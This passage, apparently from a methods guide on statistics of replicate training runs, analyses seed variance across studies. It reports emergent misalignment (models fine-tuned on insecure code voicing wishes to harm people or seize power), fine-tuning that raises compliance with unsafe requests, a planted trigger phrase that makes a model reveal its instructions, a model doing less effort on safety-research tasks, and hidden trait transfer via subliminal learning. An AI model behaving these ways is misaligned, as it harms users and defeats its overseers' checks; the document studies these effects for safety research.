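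Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in MultiBERTs, their 25 pretraining runs of BERT. For each model, they measured the correlation across 60 occupations between its tendency to link an occupation with "he" or "she" and the real share of women in it. To reduce the bias, they then trained each model further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26.

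The models' correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but each altered model had started as one of the originals, so the researchers could compare it with its own earlier version. This *paired* comparison cancels out any bias that a model kept from its pretraining, and it gave a p-value of 0.001.

Pairing also helps with small samples. If the change has no effect, each pair's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Five improvements out of five then have a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. Pairing brings much benefit only if both runs in a pair branch from the same trained model. Chang and colleagues found that giving two separate pretraining runs the same seed made the models only slightly more alike.

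Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text to see whether this reduced the bias further. None of these models corresponded to a particular model in the other group, so the bootstrap drew runs separately from each group. The average correlation was 0.19 for the new models and 0.26 for the models with only the extra training. Whether this difference looked significant depended on what the bootstrap resampled.

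| What varies between samples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The first p-value is good evidence that new runs would show the same difference on these 60 occupations. It is not evidence about other occupations, which a general claim about gender bias has to cover. The higher p-value for occupations alone suggests that the limited number of occupations caused more of the uncertainty than the limited number of runs. Adding occupations would therefore have improved the test with less compute than more pretraining.

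The Multi-Bootstrap cannot compensate for too few training runs. Its mathematical justification assumes large numbers of both runs and questions. With three runs, resampling understates the variance due to training by a third on average, and with one run it estimates that variance as zero.

### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people or take power when asked about other subjects.

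In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widespread this is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and an AI grader scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's.

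Two models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and three on one seed only.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 (p < 0.05) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

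According to the paper's text, six models never showed the effect, but its table lists seven. Seven is probably right, because it brings the total to 12.

In the three mixed cases, one seed gave a significant result and the other did not. This doesn't show that the seed decided whether the model became misaligned, because two effects of nearly the same size can differ in significance. Llama's 0.99 was not significant, for example, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 was. To show that two seeds differ, a researcher has to test the difference between their effects.

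The published figures allow a rough version of that test. For Llama, the effect of 0.99 in one seed was not significant, so its standard error was probably above 0.51. The effect of 2.06 in the other seed was significant at the 0.001 level, so its standard error was below 0.63. If both seeds had the same standard error, somewhere in that range, the difference between the effects, 1.07, is 1.2 to 1.5 times its own standard error, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The same reasoning gives a ratio below 0.8 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. For Qwen3-30B-Base the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.7, so its seeds may really have differed.

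The significant results also involve pseudoreplication. Each p-value comes from many completions by one secure-code model and one insecure-code model, and two models trained on the same code might also have differed. GPT-OSS-20B moved the opposite way by an average of 0.97 points, about as far as Llama did on its first seed. With two runs of each kind, the p-value from a permutation test for any single model can't go below 1/6. DeepSeek-V3.1's effects of 3 and 4 points are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence against chance is weaker for effects near 1 point.

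Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, because models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. For each run, they looked for the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8 on both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who applied the first Qwen run's step 24 to the second would have stopped too late. Early stopping therefore requires testing checkpoints from the run the developer intends to use.

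### Five fine-tunes of each kind

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the proportion of these requests that the model fulfilled.

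Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, but by an uncertain amount. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through one data set scored between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. A range of 0.09 across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Random sampling of the responses could account for at most about 0.02, so most of the variation probably came from training. (This was the widest range among many, so the usual variation was smaller.)

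As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions and the training procedure but replaced the human-written answers with ones that the original Llama model had generated. Across five seeds, harmfulness was much lower than with human-written answers. This suggests that the harmfulness came mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers, not from fine-tuning as such.

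Llama models were more harmful on average when the software sampled their answers at random than when it always chose the most likely token. Because the ranges for the two settings overlapped, Fraser and colleagues warn that someone with a single fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because that person would test the model under both settings, and every model could become more harmful with random sampling despite the overlap. Comparing each model's results under the two settings would show whether any became less harmful with random sampling.

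Comparing two conditions within one finished model requires no replicate runs. With enough matched tasks, a developer could confirm that a new model puts less effort into tasks described as safety research. But blaming the new training recipe because an older model lacked the problem relies on only one run of each recipe, so the difference could be run-to-run variation.

### Picking a lucky seed

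Reporting only the best of several replicate runs can be misleading. Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst run scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. According to Picard, many people in computer vision would consider a gap of that size a significant advance.

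The best run was no better than chance would predict. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 90.9% here. Even the best of ten draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a researcher tries ten seeds of a new method that has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one run exceeds a threshold that only 5% of ordinary runs exceed.

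Researchers can select lucky runs without meaning to. Picard points out that they adjust a method many times before publishing it, and each adjustment also amounts to a new draw of the seed. If they keep changes that raise the score, they will keep some lucky runs too. Reviewers who prefer higher scores then select again among the submitted papers.

Picard also concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread of scores stayed the same after the models had stopped improving. That doesn't follow, since luck on a fixed set of test images would also produce a steady spread. When Jordan tested the best runs of a similar classifier on different images, almost all of their advantage disappeared.

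Choosing among seeds can bring a real benefit when the models behave differently by more than chance, as they often do on unusual or unsafe prompts. A developer can legitimately train five models and release the safest. The score used to choose it will usually be too favourable, so the developer should test the model again on new prompts. To compare training recipes fairly, developers should choose the number of runs beforehand and report them all.

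### Gains that change sign

*Pre-pretraining* is a short phase of training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training on ordinary text. Studies of it show how much a conclusion can depend on one run. An earlier experiment found that the technique could reduce the amount of ordinary text needed by a third, but that figure came from a single run.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining with six European languages, four kinds of bracket sequence and two tokenizers. They trained their smallest models on all 48 combinations, with three seeds each.

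| Result across three seeds | Set-ups | Expected if gains and losses were coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs gained | 20 | 6 |
| Some gained and some lost | 22 | 36 |
| All three runs lost | 6 | 6 |

In 22 of the 48 set-ups, a researcher with only one run could have reported either a benefit or a harm, depending on the run. Yet there were many more consistent gains than coin flips would produce, so the technique probably helps in some cases. In one combination of brackets and tokenizer, all three runs improved in all six languages. Three gains in a single set-up are much weaker evidence, because three coin flips all come up heads one time in eight. The coin-flip comparison is only approximate, since several set-ups share the same control runs.

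*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests larger models, mostly with one run per set-up. It calls a gain stable if the average gain over several checkpoints of the run exceeds the standard deviation across those checkpoints. This criterion can miss differences between runs. In one set-up with three seeds, the first run became better at repeating a list of words from earlier in the text, with an average improvement three times the standard deviation across checkpoints. The second run became slightly worse, and the third improved.

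That matters because the paper attributes the benefit of pre-pretraining to this kind of retrieval. Its broader results still support an improvement in retrieval, which appeared in all 12 combinations of model size and training text. If gains and losses were equally likely and the 12 comparisons were independent, the chance of 12 gains would be 1 in 4,096. Single runs of many set-ups can therefore be good evidence of an effect's usual direction, even when each run is weak evidence about its own set-up.

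### Replicates at a smaller scale

Replicates of a large model are expensive, so a developer might train twenty small models instead and apply the results to the large one. This assumes that the change has the same effect at both sizes or, if the developer uses only the spread among the small models, that replicates vary equally at both sizes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured run-to-run variation in only one model family, and acknowledges that applying that figure to other families is an assumption.

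Emergent misalignment shows how the first assumption can fail. Schreiber and Goldstein found it on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion weights. A developer who trained twenty replicates of a model with 8 billion weights might have measured the effect of insecure code precisely, found no harm, and been wrong about the larger model. A change in training can also have opposite effects in different model families. The extra training phase that lowered accuracy in the Greek experiments went with higher accuracy in another company's model (68.1% against 62.5%), but there was only one run with the phase and one without, so the reversal may be chance.

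Replicate runs of small models are more convincing when the developer trains several sizes and the effect changes smoothly with size. Even then, a single run at the largest size can only show whether the trend's prediction is roughly right.

### Many experiments in one run

To reduce the compute needed per experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once while pretraining a single model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the training data. One added texts about invented people and places to measure how many times a fact must appear in the training data before a model learns it. Another inserted answers to test questions. A third planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its instructions.

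The control was a publicly available model trained almost identically but without the experiments. The two models' average accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was 55.15% and 55.51%. The combined run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. The published version of the paper (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports experiments with models of up to 2.7 billion weights.

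The method assumes that the experiments are independent, meaning that they don't affect one another's outcomes. Let *Y*ᵢ(*S*) be the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that includes the set of experiments *S*. Then *Y*ᵢ({*i*}) must have the same distribution as *Y*ᵢ({*i*} ∪ *T*) for every set *T* of other experiments.

To test beforehand whether the experiments would affect one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and briefly continued its training with data from one experiment, at a high dose of about 1% of the text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment in turn and for all of them together, and found no significant effect of one experiment on another's outcome. The same test did detect dependence between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on a related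 set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points.

Each of the ten experiments could be trained with any of 512 subsets of the other nine, but this check tried only single experiments and the full combination. Effects were somewhat smaller in the full combination than when the model trained on one experiment at a time, which Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute to the difficulty of learning so much at once. By the strict definition, this difference is a dependence between experiments, although the real run used a much lower dose. The check also did not suit one of the ten experiments, which tested whether models can complete texts word for word without having seen them in that form.

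Inserting some test questions in a combined run's training data and leaving out similar ones gives a fair comparison within that model, and using many questions makes the comparison precise. Inserting the answer to a question four times raised accuracy on such questions by about one point, and inserting it 144 times raised accuracy by 19 points. But a combined run is still one training run, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary with another seed. Agreement with earlier studies suggests that the general patterns don't depend on one run.

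The design works best for small additions to the data with specific effects, such as learning a fact or responding to a trigger phrase. It is less suitable for a reward or data set that might change the model's general character. If two experiments both altered how much the model flatters, for example, the developer could not tell how much each had contributed.

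## Why a new seed or altered data is not always a clean counterfactual

A *clean counterfactual* is a comparison in which only the factor of interest differs. To learn what a data set did to a model, a developer would ideally compare the model with one from the same training run without that data set. If the developer deletes the data and retrains with the same seed, the deletion also changes other things, such as the length of training, and even a trivial change can make the rest of the run unfold differently.

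### How tiny differences grow

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, made the training of a small image classifier fully repeatable, so that two runs with the same settings gave identical networks. They then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training images, the accuracy of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate.

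Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks with a change to one weight and 100 for each ordinary source of randomness. The networks' final scores were similar, but many of their answers differed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
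| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the chip's software library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources of randomness together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The altered weight only triggers the divergence, which training then amplifies. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with linear models, which have no hidden layers, changing one weight altered no test answers. Adding a single hidden layer brought the divergence back.

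Deleting a suspect document also changes the weights, so it triggers the same divergence. The new model then differs from the old one partly because of the document's content and partly because of a disturbance that almost any change would have caused. Fixing the seed and using perfectly repeatable hardware does not remove this disturbance. A developer can measure it with placebo deletions, training several models that each lack a different random set of documents of the same size as the suspect set. If deleting the suspect documents changes the behaviour no more than the placebo deletions do, the change is not evidence that their content mattered.

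Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in training a network is most sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and continued training both with the same batches and random choices. They then blended the two final sets of weights in different proportions and measured the barrier, which is the largest rise in loss above the level expected from the two networks' own losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an equal blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.8, which suggests that the two runs have settled on separate solutions.

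Altering one weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. The same alteration 0.5% of the way through had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large alterations, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Longer warm-up (a gradual increase in the size of the first updates) and wider, shallower networks reduced the early sensitivity but did not remove it. Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the "butterfly effect", a name from chaos theory, although the distance between their networks did not show the exponential growth that the simplest theory of chaos predicts.

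Summers and Dinneen had reached a seemingly different conclusion. They kept their networks identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the random choices differ, and final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. But their runs received new random differences at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single alteration. The two studies also measured different things, and two networks with no barrier between them can still classify individual images differently. Training is most sensitive to a single small change early on, but continuing differences in data order can also make runs diverge later.

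### When pairing runs by seed helps

Many researchers give each treated run the same seed as one control run, hoping that the shared randomness will cancel. How much it cancels depends on the correlation *ρ* between the scores of the paired runs. If each recipe has a run-to-run variance of σ², the average difference over *n* pairs has a variance of

2σ²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

Pairing halves the number of runs needed for a given precision when the correlation is 0.5, but barely reduces it when the correlation is near zero.

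Jordan's experiments let us estimate this correlation for small image classifiers. Jordan wrote a program with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations applied to training images. When some seeds stay fixed, the proportion by which the variance falls estimates the correlation between runs that share those seeds, assuming the fixed choices are typical. Fixing the data order and image alterations lowered the variance by 26% in training runs of four passes. In runs of 64 passes, the standard deviation fell only from 0.160 to 0.158 points, a drop of about 2% in variance, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

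Sharing every seed also does little to make long runs agree. Jordan trained pairs of models that differed only in one starting weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one model of each pair. After short training, these pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with entirely different seeds. After long training, the two kinds of pair disagreed at almost the same rate.

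Pairing can also make a small experiment less precise. With three runs of each recipe, an unpaired t-test has four degrees of freedom and multiplies the standard error by 2.78 to get a 95% interval. A paired test has two and multiplies it by 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above roughly 0.6.

Shared seeds are more likely to help when both runs branch from a network that is already well trained. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though how much more stable depended on the task. But for some language models, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. Among checkpoints of a BERT model taken at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the last gave the largest barriers after fine-tuning on two of the language tasks. Fine-tuning the language model OLMo on school mathematics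 showed a similar trend. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes fragile when the data change.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) tested many combinations of two seeds, one for the added output weights and one for the data order. Fixing either seed lowered the standard deviation only slightly, so most of the benefit of pairing fine-tuned models must come from sharing a base model, as in the MultiBERTs comparison.

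If the treated and control runs branch late, say after 90% of training, the difference between them measures only the effect of seeing the data set near the end. The same data might have had a different effect at the beginning.

### Sources of randomness that do not add up

The loss figures from *Pre-training under infinite compute* show how much the effects of the initial weights and the data order can overlap. If the two sources contributed independently, their variances (the squared standard deviations) would add. In units of 0.00001, the variance is 5.8 when only the initial weights vary and 5.2 when only the data order varies. These sum to 11.0, but the variance when both vary is only 6.7.

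The missing piece is an interaction. The total variance is

*V*ᵢ + *V*ₒ + *V*ᵢₒ,

where *V*ᵢ is the part due to the initial weights alone, *V*ₒ the part due to the data order alone, and *V*ᵢₒ the part due to particular combinations of the two. An experiment that varies only the initial weights measures, on average, *V*ᵢ + *V*ᵢₒ. One that varies only the data order measures *V*ₒ + *V*ᵢₒ. Adding the two experiments counts the interaction twice, so subtracting the total gives its size:

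*V*ᵢₒ = 11.0 − 6.7 = 4.3.

The initial weights alone account for 6.7 − 5.2 = 1.5 of the total, and the data order alone for 0.9. The remaining 4.3, nearly two thirds of the total, depends on the combination of the two. On these figures, few sets of starting weights do well regardless of data order. A set that does well with one order may do badly with another, as expected when training amplifies any small difference.

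Claims about how much of the variance each source produces can therefore mislead. One researcher could report that initialisation produces 86% of the variance, and another could report from the same experiment that data order produces 77%. Both calculations would be correct, but each percentage includes the whole interaction between initialisation and data order.

Five runs per condition give only loose estimates. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs extends from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. When both seeds varied, the estimate was 0.0082, which gives an interval of 0.0049 to 0.0236. The value expected if the two seeds did not interact, 0.0105, is well inside this interval, so these 15 runs could not have ruled out that the seeds' effects simply add.

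Jordan's experiment has 4,000 runs per condition, enough to test whether the three sources of randomness contribute separately. After 64 passes, varying any one source alone gave about the same standard deviation as varying all three. Three separate contributions of 0.158 points would have combined to 0.27, but the observed standard deviation with all three varied was 0.160, with a standard error of about 0.002. In shorter runs the sources overlapped less. After a single pass, varying one source gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three.

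Studies also disagree about whether initial weights or data order causes more variation between runs, which may partly reflect how they measure it. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the training loss of pairs of runs at each step and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 0.0111 when only the initial weights differed and 0.0162 when only the data order differed. But runs with different data orders are measured on different text at each step, so even two identical models would show a gap. The study smoothed the loss, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. Measuring every run on the same test documents would give a fairer comparison.

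### What a data seed changes

In the *PolyPythias* runs, changing the "data order" changes the training examples as well as their order, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

Suppose a sequence holds 2,000 tokens, and documents A, B and C have 1,500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. In the order A, B, C, the first sequence contains all of A and the first half of B, and the second contains the rest of B and all of C. In the order B, A, C, all of B fits in the first sequence and A is split. A model trained on the first order has to predict the second half of B without seeing the first half. A new seed that changes the document order can therefore change what the model can learn from B, as well as when it learns it.

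Van der Wal and colleagues therefore speak of "batch composition" instead of data order. For the model with 160 million weights, they also released six runs that separate the effect of batch composition from the effect of the initial weights. Three use the original run's initial weights with a new data seed, and the other three use its data with new initial weights.

The runs with new initial weights are a clean test of initialisation because they train on the same sequences in the same order. The runs with a new data seed change both the order of the documents and the places where the software cuts them. To separate these effects, a researcher could pack the documents once and then shuffle only the packed sequences.

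Each of the six runs also shares either its data seed or its weight seed with the original run. The runs therefore show the effect of a new data seed with only one set of initial weights. If the interaction is as large as estimated above, the effect could differ with another set. Together with the original, the runs fill seven cells of a grid of four data seeds and four weight seeds. Nine more runs would complete the grid and allow an estimate of the interaction.

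### One corpus behind every seed

A new seed changes the order of the training text but not the text itself. Suppose a web crawl happens to include a large forum whose members use the word "goblin" constantly. Every replicate trains on that forum, so the habit appears in all of them and correctly counts as typical of the recipe. A second crawl made in the same way might have missed the forum. Comparing replicates would not reveal this, but a developer who plans to collect new text for the next model needs to know it.

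This adds a level above pretraining runs in the nested design. If a recipe's average behaviour varies between samples of text with variance σ*c*², a study that uses one corpus has a standard error of at least σ*c* for any claim about the method of collecting text, however many seeds it uses.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) measured part of this variation. It took a model with 1.6 billion weights that had completed 90% of its training on 160 billion tokens, and finished the training three times on three sets of text with no documents in common. The average scores on ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Scores on single tests varied more, such as 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 on one test of common sense.

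The three models shared their first 144 billion tokens, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of what would happen with an entirely new corpus. Their data also diverged only late in training, when Kwok and colleagues found image classifiers hardest to disturb. Without a run that only reordered the same final text, it is unclear whether the differences came from the new documents or from the kind of variation that any new seed would produce.

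A more direct test would split the documents at random into two halves and train models with several seeds on each. If the two groups of models differ by more than seed variation explains, the sample of text matters. The test would probably exaggerate how much sampling matters for the full corpus, because each half is a smaller sample and rare sources are more likely to fall mostly on one side.

### Removing a data set

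Suppose a training set has 10 million examples, the developer suspects 5% of them, and each batch holds 1,000. A single pass takes 10,000 steps with the suspect data and 9,500 without it. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on a schedule that covers the whole run. If the developer keeps the old schedule, the shorter run stops before the rate reaches its lowest value. Compressing the schedule to fit the shorter run avoids this but changes the size of nearly every update.

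Removing even one example also changes the batches. Every later example moves forward one place, so each later batch loses its first example to the batch before it and gains one from the batch after. If the program shuffles the data after the deletion, the same seed will usually produce an unrelated order because the shuffle is arranging a different number of examples.

There are several ways to build the control, and each lets something different change.

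| Control | What it preserves | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the data and train on the rest once | One pass through every other example | Number of steps, learning-rate schedule, batches |
| Delete the data and repeat some of the rest | Number of steps | How often the model sees the repeated examples |
| Replace the data with other text | Number of examples and steps | Adds whatever the new text teaches |
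| Leave the data in place but give it no weight in the updates | Number of steps, and the order and grouping of the rest | Number of examples behind each update |

Giving the data zero weight keeps the most of the original run's structure, but it isn't a perfectly clean counterfactual. If 50 of the 1,000 examples in a batch have zero weight and the program still divides by 1,000, the update shrinks by about 5%. If the program divides by 950, the update keeps its size but becomes slightly noisier. In a language model trained on packed sequences, the suspect text may also remain in the context for the document after it.

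Deletion suits a developer who is deciding whether to leave the data out of the next model, while replacement suits one who has a particular substitute in mind. If the behaviour disappears after deletion and after replacement with each of two quite different texts, there is much stronger evidence that the suspect data caused it.

Research on *training-data attribution* tries to find which training examples are responsible for a model's output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly but usually takes too much computing power. Influence functions instead estimate how the output would change if one example had very slightly more weight in training.

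Slightly changing a data set's weight in training and removing the data set entirely can give very different estimates of its influence. Suppose a habit's frequency depends on the data set's weight *w* according to the invented formula 1 − e^(−3*w*). At the normal weight of 1, the model shows the habit 95% of the time. The slope there is 3e^(−3), or about 0.15, so a straight-line estimate predicts that removing the data would lower the frequency to 80%, but it would actually fall to zero. The data set is the habit's only cause, but its effect is so close to its maximum at the normal weight that a slight change in weight barely alters the frequency.

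Attribution scores also depend on the seed. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions and two other common methods, TRAK and TracIn, give inconsistent scores when only the shuffling of the training data changes. An example that ranks as highly influential in one run may not in another. *f-INE* proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test, which measures how easily the distribution of measurements made with the training example can be told apart from the distribution made without it.

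Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask how a data set affects the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. They identify training examples that greatly change the distribution without necessarily changing its mean. For instance, with a certain data set, every run might flatter users on 10% of prompts, while without it half the runs do so on 0% and half on 20%. A comparison of averages would find no effect. But the difference matters a great deal to a developer who can afford only one run, because the data set removes the risk of getting a model that flatters users on 20% of prompts. A permutation test can detect such an effect if it compares the spread of the two groups instead of their means, though this usually takes more runs.

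### Shuffled data as a control

Shuffling the data avoids some of these problems, because the number of examples and steps stays the same. But a simple shuffle often destroys far more than the mechanism being tested. Ecologists had the same problem with fully random matrices, which erased the difference between common and rare species.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on film reviews and suspects that it treats horror films as bad. Shuffling all the labels would remove any link between horror and negative labels, but it would also remove the link between "awful" and negative labels, so the network could only memorise the training examples. If the suspected bias then disappeared, it would do so along with everything else the classifier had learned. A better control would be to choose training reviews so that horror and other films had the same share of negative labels.

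Shuffling the words in a sentence destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary. If whole sentences are shuffled instead, the grammar survives and the document's argument is broken up. Scrambled text is also harder to predict, which changes the errors that drive every update. The random pronoun swaps that Sellam and colleagues used against gender bias are a much narrower intervention, because they weaken the link between occupation and gender but leave most of each sentence unchanged.

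Shuffling can still be informative when the result is surprising. In *subliminal learning*, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, generates seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the data then acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's responses destroyed the effect, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts. The shuffled lists contained the same numbers, so the frequency of each number was not enough to pass on the trait. But the shuffle removed every pattern in their order at once, so the result does not show which one mattered.

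### Models that share a starting point

Subliminal learning also bears on what counts as a neutral control, because a model's initial weights may affect what it learns from a given text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the original work by Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights and gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should help transfer.

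A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. The teacher starts with the same weights as the student and acquires its trait through a small change Δ in those weights. For some unrelated input, let *J* be the list of numbers that says how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*·Δ, the sum of each weight's change times its effect. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

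*η*(*J*·Δ)*J*,

where *η* is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ in the same way. The result is *η*(*J*·Δ)², which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has no connection with the trait. A student with other initial weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

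The argument shows that a shared starting point is sufficient, at least for small changes, but not that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that it is necessary, because the student must have the same internal structures linking the trait to the numbers. The paper allows for an exception if training on similar data naturally produces such structures.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the initial weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture of base models, and found that transfer did not require the teacher and student to share any of them. This contradicts the view that a shared start is essential, though a shared start could still make transfer stronger. Different corpora of ordinary text also have much in common, so transfer without a shared start may turn out to be the usual case.

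When a developer builds a control recipe using replacement text written by another model, that text may carry traits that no reader would notice. Filtering out references to the suspect behaviour would not necessarily remove these traits. The risk seems greatest when the model that wrote the text and the model being trained are copies of the same base model, but the newer results suggest that using an unrelated model does not fully eliminate it.

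Text that a model wrote itself causes a further problem. If a model trains on answers drawn from its own probabilities *p*(*s*), the average first update is proportional to

Σ *p*(*s*) ∇log *p*(*s*) = Σ ∇*p*(*s*) = 0,

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, such data give the model no reason to change.

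This affects the control that Fraser and colleagues used, in which Llama's own answers replaced the human-written ones. These answers may have done less harm because their style was familiar, or because a Llama model has little to learn from them. The control keeps the number of steps the same but may greatly reduce how much training changes the model. A further control, with harmless answers from an unrelated model, could help distinguish these explanations.

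### Whether training forgets its starting point

If training erased all trace of the initial weights, it would not matter which ones a developer drew. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They multiplied the random initial weights of image classifiers by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained ten seeds at each scale.

With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, the starting scale had a lasting effect. With batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every group of networks learned more than 99.5% of the training images. Extending training to 5,000 passes barely changed this gap. With Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the gap between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 points.

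Das and colleagues propose that forgetting progresses with a quantity other than the number of passes. For plain gradient descent, this quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. If the number of passes is fixed, making the batch eight times as large reduces the quantity by a factor of 64, because there are one eighth as many steps and the sum is divided by a number eight times as large. Making the learning rate ten times as high increases it by a factor of 100.

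The effects of raising the batch size from 16 to 128 and the learning rate tenfold should nearly cancel out, and the gaps between scales were indeed similar.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Gap between best and worst scale (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Well-tuned gradient descent, with a high learning rate and weight decay, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy. So whether the scale of the initial weights still affects the trained network depends on the whole training setup.

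Training that removes the effect of the scale may not remove the effect of the seed. Das and colleagues compared averages over ten seeds, and two groups of networks can have the same average accuracy even when every network gives a different pattern of answers. Mutlu's paired networks, for example, disagreed on about 3% of images despite similar accuracy. The disagreement rate also depended on the training recipe. In a later comparison of five pairs, an activation function that lets inactive units continue to learn lowered average disagreement from 2.56% to 1.44%.

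The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the initial weights matter mainly as one of many small differences that training amplifies. A particular seed would then have no recognisable effect of its own, but changing it would still change the pattern of answers. Chang and colleagues' language models fit this, since each pretraining run had its own pattern of failures but sharing the initial weights made no detectable difference.
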